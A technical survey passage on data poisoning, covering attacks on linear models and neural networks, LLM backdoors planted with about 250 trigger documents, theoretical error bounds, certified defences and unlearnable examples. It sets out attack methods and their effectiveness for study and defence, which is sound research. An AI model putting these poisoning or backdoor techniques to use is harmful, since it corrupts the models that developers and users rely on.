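Suppose that every clean example has a score of 1 or −1 under the target weights. Each correctly classified example contributes −0.27 to the average, and each misclassified one contributes 0.73. If the weights misclassify half the data, the average is 0.23 and τ is 0.83, so the attacker needs at least 83 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. That minimum rises to 263 if the weights misclassify everything and falls to 11 if they misclassify 30%. If they misclassify less than about 27%, τ is zero.

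The threshold τ applies to particular weights, and different weights can produce the same errors. Dividing all the weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the scores to 0.1 and −0.1. τ then falls from 2.63 to 0.19 for weights that misclassify everything. But a poisoned example still needs a score of 1.28, which now requires features ten times as large. The derivation allows features of any size, so a defender who limits them can make the true requirement much higher than τ.

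Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on a small two-dimensional dataset, using target weights that misclassified every example. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy from 100% to zero only once the poisoning ratio reached τ. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a poisoned example's influence grows without limit as the example moves further away.

With c classes, the constant becomes W((c − 1)/e), which is 1.10 for ten classes, so the threshold is about a quarter as high. For a neural network, the condition applies only to the last layer. No poison can produce the target weights unless the condition is met, and even then there may be none that can.

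### What 3% poison achieved

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost. The last column gives τ with the two-class constant, which Lu and colleagues found a better guide to their results than the lower multiclass constant.

| Network (Lu and colleagues, 2023) | TGDA, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Target weights themselves | τ |
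|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 | 1.08 |

Using the multiclass constant would lower the three thresholds to roughly 0.25, 0.33 and 0.10, still far above 0.03, so a poisoning ratio of 3% is provably too small to produce any of these target weights. Poisoning at that ratio nevertheless did more than half as much damage as the target weights on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. Training moved the model part of the way towards the target, so a ratio below the threshold τ does not guarantee safety.

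The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data and the victim's architecture. The poisoned images could also have pixel values outside the range of the clean ones. Clipping them to that range reduced the rise in the MNIST network's test error from 9.55 points to 5.87, so a basic check on incoming data would have prevented more than a third of the damage.

Lu and colleagues also tested Sever, a defence that looks for training examples with unusual gradients. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the examples that stand out most in that direction. Poisoned examples that have to offset many clean ones should have large gradients, so Sever should be well suited to detecting them.

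| MNIST model, 3% poison (Lu and colleagues, 2023) | No defence | Sever | Clipped pixels | Clipped pixels and Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| CNN | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

Sever prevented 42% of the damage to the CNN when the attacker could use any pixel values, but only about a quarter when the pixels were clipped, presumably because clipped images have less extreme gradients. It also helped less as the amount of poison grew. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, the CNN still lost 21.05 points of accuracy, compared with 23.80 without Sever. In all these tests, Sever removed as many examples as the attacker had added, a number that a real defender would have to guess. Against TGDA, Sever made little difference to the CNN, reducing the drop in accuracy from 1.11 points to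 0.98. Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, also reduced the damage from Gradient Canceling.

### Poisoning a pre-trained network's last layer

Many developers download a network that has already learned general features from a large collection of images, keep its weights fixed, and train only a new linear layer on their own labelled data. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, asked whether an attacker could still do much damage if the downloaded network was trustworthy. Because the victim trains only a linear layer, the training problem is convex, and the attacker regains some of the advantages of attacking linear models.

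The researchers trained the last layer on CIFAR-10 in two settings. In one, the feature extractor had also learned from CIFAR-10 images, without their labels, and accuracy without poison was 89.71%. In the other, it had learned from ImageNet, and accuracy without poison was 93.03%. The attacker then added 1,500 poisoned images, equal to 3% of the training set.

| Attack with 3% poison (Lu and colleagues, 2024) | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 extractor | Accuracy lost, ImageNet extractor |
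|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, images close to clean ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Decoder | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, strong similarity penalty | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, weaker similarity penalty | 12.44 | 33.45 |

The first row shows the most damage, but its poisoned images look like noise and can have values about 100 times as large as normal ones, so any inspection would find them. Once the attacker had to keep the images close to clean ones, nearly all the damage disappeared.

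Lu and colleagues got much of it back by splitting the problem in two. They first used Gradient Canceling to find harmful features, meaning the numbers that the extractor passes to the last layer. If an attacker could insert such features directly, the losses would be 36.61 and 43.02 points, even though the features themselves were only slightly unusual. The attacker then has to find ordinary-looking images that produce those features. One method trains a decoder network to turn features back into images. The other, feature matching, takes the clean image whose features are already closest to the harmful ones and adjusts its pixels. It minimises

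γ/2 · ‖f(x) − z‖² + β/2 · ‖x − x₀‖²,

where f is the extractor, z the harmful features, x₀ the clean image and x the poisoned one. The constants γ and β set the balance between matching the features and keeping the image similar.

As in the search for an adversarial example, the attacker makes a small change to an image to move it a long way in the network's feature space, but then adds the image to the training set instead of showing it to a trained classifier. With the ImageNet extractor, about a tenth of the poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values, so a range check would remove some of the poisoned images that caused the largest losses in the last two rows.

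### Differentiating through a whole training run

Gradient Canceling fixes the final weights in advance, so it doesn't have to work out how training responds to the poison. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to work this out directly for large networks. A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to some aspect of its training, in this case the poisoned data.

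The calculation works backwards through training and needs the weights at every step. Back-gradient optimisation recovers them by undoing the steps, but many training methods don't allow this, and rounding errors accumulate. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, Replay, gets an exact result by saving the weights at a few points and rerunning the training in between to recover the rest. For T training steps, it stores about k·log_k(T) sets of weights and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times, where k is a number the user chooses. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, that means about 30 stored sets and four training runs.

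Even an exact metagradient can be useless if the trained model's performance changes too erratically as the training data change. The researchers often got infinite values with ordinary training methods for this reason. They altered the network to make its response smoother, for instance by averaging neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum, and by dividing the final scores by ten.

The attack on CIFAR-10 replaced 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%). Each round trained a new network from random weights, computed the metagradient, and changed the poisoned images in the direction that raised the validation loss, while keeping all pixel values valid. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, so the number of errors nearly tripled.

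A real attacker can't choose the victim's network, so the researchers also tested the finished poison on an ordinary version without the smoothing changes. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a loss of 10.2 points, or four times the share of poison. In 2022, Lu and colleagues had set the goal of causing a drop far larger than the share of poison, since attackers can do this in simpler problems.

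Engstrom and colleagues also retested Gradient Canceling, which lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, compared with 13.73 points in the original experiment. They attribute the difference to their requirement that pixel values be valid. That may not fully explain it, because clipped poison still lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 5.87 points, and the two CIFAR-10 experiments used different training procedures. The retest still suggests that the published figures for Gradient Canceling overstate what an attacker with realistic images could do. The metagradient result is stronger evidence of a threat, though it comes from one dataset and a short training run of 12 passes through the data.

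### Making new poison at every step

All these attackers prepare their poison once, before the victim starts training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) assumes a much more powerful attacker, who sees the current weights before each update and can add new images to that update's batch. The attacker works out which gradient would do the most harm, then searches for valid images that produce a gradient close to it. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, far fewer than a typical network has weights, so an exact match may not exist.

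When poison made up 1% of each batch, three of four CIFAR-10 training runs using plain stochastic gradient descent diverged, leaving the network no better than random guessing. The attack failed against Adam, a common training method that rescales each update. With Adam, best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3% at 1% poison and to 62.1% at 20%. Someone who posts images online and waits for a developer to collect them couldn't mount this attack, but a participant in shared training who can watch the weights might be able to.

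*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) concerns a weakness of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative and stop learning if that happens for every example. The attacker adds synthetic labelled examples to lower accuracy and lengthen training. The attacker doesn't control the starting weights or the order of the data.

### One wrong prediction costs less

An attacker who wants a single wrong answer needs far less influence over the network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Each was meant to make the network misclassify one photograph of a plane as a chosen class, and on average the attacks succeeded in 79% of training runs. A success adds one error among 10,000 test images, raising the total error rate by 0.01 percentage points.

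Success rates varied widely around the average. About 59% of the attacks worked every time, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Photographs whose predicted class kept changing during clean training were easier to attack, probably because they lie close to the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to misclassify them. Xu and colleagues also use the threshold τ to estimate how much poison an attack would need without running it. They change the clean weights just enough to misclassify the chosen photograph, then compute τ for the new weights.

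### Backdoors in language models

The best-known recent result on poisoning concerns large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of web pages. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments these models read and write).

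The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 weren't enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's.

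This attack is a backdoor, although Souly and colleagues call it a denial-of-service attack, which suggests an indiscriminate attack on availability. It has almost no effect on the total error rate. If one in a million ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor can raise the error rate by at most one in a million. To cause more failures, the attacker has to get the trigger into other people's prompts, which means changing test inputs as well as training data. The trigger then works much like a universal perturbation, except that the attacker has trained the model to respond to it.

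In an experiment on synthetic data in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), raising the share of poisoned training data from 1% to 5% increased the success rate of a strong backdoor trigger from 70% to 92%. The classifier's accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed at 93%.

The number of poisoned documents needed for indiscriminate damage probably doesn't stay constant as models grow. Souly and colleagues suggest that it does for attacks with a rare trigger because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the greater amount of clean data. The idea behind Gradient Canceling points to another advantage of a rare trigger, which is that clean documents don't contain it, so their gradients hardly oppose what the model learns about it. An attacker who wants bad answers to ordinary prompts has to work against all the clean text that teaches good ones, and larger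 models train on more of it. If so, 250 documents would do less general damage to a larger model. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and Souly and colleagues did not test it.

The available measurements show little damage without the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The model almost never switched without the trigger, even after a similar phrase. But this test would not detect a slight decline in the quality of its English.

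*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) comes closer to testing general behaviour. Its one-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on data with a gibberish backdoor in 0.01% of the text and a second backdoor, for extracting hidden prompts, in another 0.1%. Without the triggers, the model behaved much like the original, although the gibberish poison alone made up a larger share of its training data than 250 documents did in any of Souly and colleagues' models. The attackers in both studies wanted normal behaviour without the trigger, so these results can't show how much harm the same amount of text would do if an attacker designed it to make the model worse at everything.

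## How much error a given share of bad training data can force

Researchers have measured the damage from particular attacks, but a better attack could do more. Learning theorists study how much error an attacker who controls a given share of the training data can force on even the best learner.

### Malicious noise and nasty noise

The theory mostly concerns two-class problems. A true rule labels every input, and the learner has a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. The attacker controls a share η of the whole training set.

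Under malicious noise, the attacker controls each new training example with probability η and can replace it with any input and any label. Under nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole sample before choosing which share η of the examples to replace, and can therefore remove the clean examples that would have helped the learner most.

In the attacks on linear models and neural networks, the attacker usually added εn points to n clean ones. Malicious noise is the closer match to these attacks, because the clean examples are still a fair sample of the clean distribution. The attacker's share of the training set is η = ε/(1 + ε), so a poisoning ratio of 3% gives η ≈ 2.9%.

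*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) separates noise from poisoning. A noise process may alter only randomly selected examples, while a poisoner chooses which examples to alter, within a fixed budget. By that definition, nasty noise is a form of poisoning.

### Making two truths produce the same data

Suppose a newsletter makes up 3% of all email, and two candidate rules differ only in whether they label it spam or legitimate. A clean sample of 100 emails contains three copies of the newsletter, all correctly labelled. The attacker adds three more copies with the opposite label.

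The training set now contains three copies labelled "spam" and three labelled "legitimate", whether the newsletter is really spam or not, so no learner can tell the two cases apart. A filter that always blocks the newsletter has an error rate of 3% if the newsletter is legitimate, and a filter that always accepts it has an error rate of 3% if it is spam. Collecting more email doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

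Diochnos gives the general proof, which goes back to Kearns and Li. Let the disputed input make up a share q of the normal distribution. Under malicious noise, it appears with its correct label at a rate of (1 − η)q. The attacker uses every opportunity to insert it with the wrong label, which happens at a rate of η. The two rates are equal when

q = η/(1 − η),

and q is then the error that the attacker can force. Since η = ε/(1 + ε), this is exactly ε. An attacker who adds 3% poison can force an error of 3%.

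A nasty attacker can force an error rate of 2η. If the newsletter makes up 6% of email, a sample of 100 contains six copies, and the attacker can produce the same tie by changing the labels on only three of them.

A learner can match both limits, given enough data, by choosing the candidate rule that makes the fewest errors on the training set. Suppose the attacker adds 3 points to 100 clean ones. The true rule gets at most those 3 wrong, so the chosen rule makes at most 3 errors on the whole set, and therefore at most 3 on the clean points. If the attacker replaces 3 of the 100 instead, the chosen rule again makes at most 3 errors on the training set. But it may also misclassify the 3 points the attacker removed, so it can make up to 6 errors on the original 100.

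The attacker's ability to choose inputs is essential here. Diochnos also describes a weaker attacker, who can change only the labels of randomly selected examples. The learner can then reach any desired accuracy as long as η is below one half, because most copies of every input still carry the correct label. The number of examples needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², so the learner needs about 22 times as much data when η is 40% as when it is 3%.

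### What a learner gains by guessing

The newsletter argument applies only to a filter that always gives the same input the same answer. A filter that tosses a coin for each copy of the newsletter is wrong half the time under either rule, so its expected error is 1.5% instead of 3%.

Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised predictions can achieve this improvement in general. Earlier work had shown that no learner could get its error below half of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, but the best known method using a realistic amount of data only got the error down to six sevenths of η/(1 − η).

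| Type of noise | Predictions | Lowest error a learner can guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Fixed | η/(1 − η) | 3% (3 added to 100) |
| Malicious | Randomised | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 1.5% (3 added to 100) |
| Nasty | Fixed | 2η | 6% (3 of 100 replaced) |
| Nasty | Randomised | 3η/2 | 4.5% (3 of 100 replaced) |
| Nasty, known input distribution | Randomised | η | 3% (3 of 100 replaced) |

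The figure of 3η/2 follows from the malicious-noise figure of ½ · η/(1 − η). After a nasty attack, the surviving clean examples represent a share 1 − η of the normal distribution. A learner with an error of τ under malicious noise has about the same error on that share and may be wrong about everything the attacker removed, so its total error can reach τ(1 − η) + η. Substituting ½ · η/(1 − η) for τ gives η/2 + η, or 3η/2. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) had proved this conversion in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, and Blanc showed that no general conversion can do better.

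A learner that knows how common each kind of input should be can get the error down to η. Instead of a full description of the distribution, it can use a set of clean, unlabelled inputs somewhat larger than the labelled training set. This could be useful in practice because unlabelled data are often cheap, but only if the attacker can't tamper with them.

The learner for malicious noise mixes many majority votes, each taken over at most seven candidate rules. Mixing single rules isn't always enough. The final classifier doesn't always have to be random. If no single input is common, the learner can make its random choices once, in advance, and keep them with almost the same error. The limits for fixed predictions therefore depend on inputs that recur often, like the newsletter. Blanc points out that a practical system could memorise the labels of such inputs.

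Choosing the rule with the fewest training errors can still be a poor method when no input is common. In Diochnos's example, the inputs are long strings of bits, all equally likely, and the candidate rules depend only on how many ones a string contains. The attacker picks some of these counts and flips just over half of the labels for each. A learner that minimises training errors then gets every string with those counts wrong, an error of nearly 2η. Blanc's result implies that a classifier could reduce this to about η, for instance by giving each affected string a fixed random label, although its predictions would then no longer follow any of the candidate rules.

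### Why practical learners lose far more

Koh and colleagues used 3% poison to add more than 20 points to the error of a linear spam filter, even though 3% poison need not add more than 3 points. The main reason is that the filter minimised the hinge loss rather than the number of training errors, and a single point can have a very large hinge loss.

Suppose a model classifies 100 clean emails perfectly with no hinge loss, and gives each of three poisoned emails a score of 30 on the wrong side of the boundary. The poisoned emails add only 3 errors, but their hinge loss is 31 each, or 93 in total. A model that fits the poisoned emails with no loss would therefore have a lower training loss if its loss on the clean emails were below 93. An email just on the wrong side of the boundary has a loss barely above 1, so such a model could misclassify about 90 of the 100 clean emails.

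Minimising errors directly can be very slow. For rules of the form "spam if the email contains all of these words", Diochnos proves that finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every case. This doesn't rule out other efficient ways to learn the same rules.

The gap between the two kinds of noise can also be much larger when learners have to be efficient. Blanc and colleagues studied learners that know the input distribution, and assumed that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For any ratio r, however large, they constructed a set of rules that an efficient learner can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at the rate η/r. These rules are built from cryptography and don't resemble ordinary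 classification tasks. The large gap disappears when the learner has to work for every input distribution.

The theorems also assume that one of the candidate rules fits the clean data perfectly, which is rarely true in practice. If the best rule has error b on clean data, then by the same counting argument the chosen rule's error is at most b + ε. So dropping this assumption alone can't explain a rise of 20 points.

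The amount of data probably matters more. The limits hold only when there are many more examples than adjustable weights. The Enron training set has 4,137 emails and 5,166 distinct words, so a linear rule may be able to fit almost any set of labels. If it can, its training errors are a poor guide to its test errors.

### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found that the damage done in practice depends far more on the dataset than on the attack. They ran four of the strongest attacks, including the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, on linear SVMs with 3% poison and no filters. The four attacks usually did similar damage to any one dataset, but the damage varied more than tenfold between datasets.

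The table shows the strongest result for each. Each MNIST task uses a pair of digits, Dogfish has photographs of dogs and fish, and Adult has census records.

| Dataset (Suya and colleagues) | Error before attack | Points added by 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
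| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On the first three datasets, the damage was close to the 3 points an ideal learner might lose, but on Enron it was more than ten times as large.

A dataset's error before the attack is a poor predictor of how vulnerable it is. The Adult dataset is hard to classify but resists poisoning. The filtered version of Enron omits the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's boundary, which almost eliminates the original errors but gives no protection against the attacks.

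Suya and colleagues explain the differences with three measurements of the clean model's scores: the separation between the two classes' average scores, the spread of scores within each class, and the range of scores that a poisoned point could have while still being a valid input, such as an image with legal pixel values. This range is about four times the separation between the classes on MNIST 1–7 and roughly 100 times the separation on Enron, so a poisoned email can be far more extreme than any normal one.

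The researchers calculated the exact effect of these factors in a very simple case. Each input is one number, the two classes follow normal curves with the same spread σ, and the learner can choose only where the boundary goes and which side belongs to which class. The best attack uses at most two kinds of point, placed at the two ends of the permitted range with the wrong labels. It has one of two results.

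With a wide enough range and enough poison, the attacker can make the learner swap the two sides. If the class averages are 4σ apart, this raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the boundary. At the same 4σ separation, a shift of σ raises the error to 8.0%. If the averages are 8σ apart, the same shift leaves the error below 0.1%, because very few points lie near the boundary. Wide separation also makes it harder to swap the sides, because the swapped rule fits the clean data so badly.

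For real datasets, the evidence is mostly a correlation across seven tasks, and the two ratios don't always rank datasets the same way. Dogfish is better separated than MNIST 4–9 relative to its spread, but its permitted range is wider, and accuracy fell slightly more on it. The researchers also varied one factor at a time on MNIST 1–7 and found that vulnerability changed gradually with it, which makes a causal link more plausible.

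Filters help by narrowing the range in which poisoned points can lie. When Suya and colleagues applied the L2 and slab filters together to the Enron dataset, the separation between classes rose from 0.01 to 0.11 of that range. The attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters.

### An upper bound for convex models

A dataset that resists four attacks might still be vulnerable to a fifth. Steinhardt and colleagues developed a way to bound the damage from any attack on a model with a convex loss, if the poisoned points must pass a fixed filter.

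As in the min-max attack, the combined loss on the clean and poisoned data stands in for the test loss. Training minimises it, so it can't end up higher than it would be at any other weights θ with all the poison at the worst permitted point. This gives, for every θ,

test loss ≲ average clean loss at θ + ε × highest loss of any permitted point at θ.

Each error has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average hinge loss also limits the error rate. In the example with scores of 30, the bound is 0 + 0.03 × 31 = 0.93, which is almost useless. If a filter allowed only points with scores between −1 and 1, the bound would be 0.03 × 2 = 0.06.

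The defender can try many values of θ and keep the lowest bound. The min-max attack does this search as it runs, so it produces both an attack and a limit on all attacks. On image data, the attack came close to that limit.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the method on MNIST 1–7, with 13,007 training images, and on Dogfish, with 1,800. They gave the filter the true average of each class. Even with 30% poison, they could guarantee an error of at most 7% on MNIST 1–7 and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack they tried caused more than 4% error. They also ran the method on Enron and on the IMDB reviews, which contain 89,527 distinct words. On these two datasets, the bounds were much higher than the damage from the attacks, partly because the bounds don't require word counts to be whole numbers.

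A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may include poison. With up to 5% poison, this made little difference on the two image datasets. With 30%, the attacker could move the averages far enough to rotate the slab filter, and then place points well outside the original limits. The error reached 40% on MNIST 1–7, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 7% under the fixed filter.

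The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that training and test loss are similar and that the filter removes no important clean data. Computing it requires the clean data, so it is more useful for comparing filters during design than for protecting a deployed system. It doesn't cover neural networks, where an attacker might steer training towards a bad local minimum.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

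*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, a method that works with any kind of model. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so adding one example doesn't move any of the others.

One added or deleted example can affect only one model, and so at most one vote. If 900 of 1,200 models vote for "7" and 200 vote for "1", the lead is 700 votes. Each vote that moves from "7" to "1" reduces the lead by two, so the attacker has to corrupt at least 350 models. The prediction is safe against any 349 added examples, whatever they contain. Altering an existing example counts as deleting one and adding another, so it can affect two models.

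Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST (about 0.8% of the training set), but against only nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.02%). Splitting the training set into more parts forces the attacker to corrupt more models, but each model then learns from fewer examples. With 1,200 parts, the 60,000 MNIST training images leave only 50 for each model, which may be enough to recognise many digits but is far too few for photographs.

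*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this trade-off is unavoidable. The conjecture is that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees somewhat by using each example to train several models.

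In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested the defence against Gradient Canceling on MNIST, with a poisoning ratio of 0.8%. The attack lowered the CNN's accuracy by 2.77 points without the defence and by 1.66 points with a vote of 1,200 models. But even without an attack, the vote lowered the CNN's accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attack.

| MNIST model (Lu and colleagues) | No defence | Vote of 1,200 models | Vote of 3,000 models |
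|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.10% | 86.65% | 85.76% |
| Three-layer network | 95.79% | 93.36% | 91.20% |
| CNN | 96.36% | 93.87% | 91.63% |

The defence helped only logistic regression. Both neural networks made more errors with it than they did under attack without it. A stronger attack could reverse this, and the undefended networks have no guarantee.

Guarantees for individual images also exaggerate the threat to the total error rate, because they are calculated as if the attacker could poison the training data differently for each image. Suppose three models vote on three images, each of which belongs to one of two classes. Models 1 and 2 are right about image A, models 2 and 3 about image B, and models 1 and 3 about image C. An attacker who corrupts one model can overturn any one of the three results, so no image has a guarantee by itself. But whichever model the attacker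 corrupts, at least one image is still classified correctly. Corrupting model 1, for example, overturns only A and C.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) includes a collective guarantee of this kind, which gives the smallest share of a test set that stays correct when an attacker must use a single budget of poisoned training data against all the inputs.

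The method also makes the pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand. When the models were already robust, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. The calculation covers only label flips and is exact only for sufficiently wide networks.

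### Solving for the worst attack exactly

For very small problems, a computer can find the worst possible attack and prove that no other is worse. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the attacker's changes, every gradient step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its variables include continuous ones, such as the weights, and ones that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether the attacker changes a particular example or whether the trained model gets a particular test input wrong. The objective can therefore be the number of test errors rather than a surrogate loss.

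A solver repeatedly divides the possible attacks into smaller groups and discards the groups that can't contain the best one. It keeps track of the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the result is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit still holds.

The three training sets were 80 flowers from the Iris dataset, 100 artificial points in two interlocking half-moons, and 320 diabetes patients. All the models were linear. On the half-moons, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. There are already about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and each choice can lead to different trained weights.

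The guarantee also applies to only one set of starting weights and one order of the training data, so a developer who retrains with a different random seed needs a new calculation. Faster methods can handle larger models because they only estimate how far the weights might move at each step, but on these small datasets their estimates were too loose to guarantee a single correct test prediction.

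## Small changes to all training inputs that ruin test accuracy

The limits on the error that poisoning can cause all assume that the learner has some clean data. If an attacker can change every training example, the corrupted share η is 1 and those limits give no protection. Even when the attacker must leave the labels alone and keep each change too small to notice, an attack can reduce an image classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples.

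### A bounded change to every image

The attacker chooses a change δᵢ for each training image xᵢ to

maximise E[L(f_θ̂(x), y)], where θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ B.

The expectation is over clean test images. As in evasion, each training image has its own perturbation budget B, usually 8/255 per pixel. The rest of the formula is the bilevel problem from poisoning.

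When an attacker adds points to a clean training set, the clean data limits their effect. Even at a poisoning ratio of 100%, where there are as many added points as clean ones, half the training set is still clean. An attacker who makes small changes to every training image leaves no clean images to limit the effect, but can't use wrong labels or extreme points.

Lu and colleagues think adding training points is a more realistic attack than changing existing ones, because changing them usually requires breaking into the victim's database. No break-in is needed when people alter their own images before publishing them, to make them useless for training. The "attacker" is then the owner of the data, and the "victim" is whoever trains on it without permission.

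### Noise that makes images look already learned

Solving the bilevel problem directly would require differentiating through the whole training run, so most methods solve an easier problem instead. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise, which lowers the training loss:

1. Train a source network for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
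2. Adjust the noise by projected gradient descent, moving down the loss instead of up.
3. Repeat until the network's error on the altered images falls below a chosen threshold.

The idea is that a network learns almost nothing from an image whose loss is already close to zero. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, training on an image pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. An image at p = 0.99 therefore has a fiftieth of the effect of one at p = 0.5.

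On CIFAR-10, adding separate noise to each training image lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, and adding one shared pattern per class lowered it to 16.42%. Noise computed on ResNet-18 also lowered other networks' accuracy, although VGG-11 still reached 29.00% with separate noise for each image.

### Adversarial examples as training data

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) raised the loss instead. They trained one network on clean data, fixed its weights, and ran 250 steps of projected gradient descent on every training image. The adversarial examples kept their original labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on them classified only 6.25% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is worse than guessing. Random noise within the same size limit left accuracy at 90.52%.

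Accuracy below 10% means that the network learned something misleading. Fowl and colleagues explain this with the example of a dog image that the attack pushes into the "cat" class. The change adds features that networks use to recognise cats, but the image is still labelled "dog". A network trained on many such images learns to associate those features with dogs, and then misclassifies real cats. When the researchers relabelled each altered image with the class the original network now assigned to it, test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

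The poisoned network correctly classified 99.99% of its altered training images but only 6.16% of their clean originals, so the clean images act as adversarial examples for it.

On ImageNet, noise that maximised error without a target class lowered test accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while noise that pushed each class towards one wrong class chosen in advance lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted noise pushes images into relatively few of the 1,000 classes, so the features it adds are poor predictors of the label.

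Huang, Ma and colleagues had found that error-maximising noise failed when each image had its own noise pattern. Their attack used 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes the different results to this increase. Fowl and colleagues also accounted for random cropping and flipping when they computed the noise, which may have helped.

### Patterns that need no model

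Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, made noise without using a network or any images. They generated a cluster of random points for each class, each around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube. They enlarged every coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, scaled the patterns down and added them to the images. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for either kind of optimised noise. Training on the altered images lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy to 13.54%. The patches were necessary because finer noise lost its effect under the random cropping and flipping that training normally includes.

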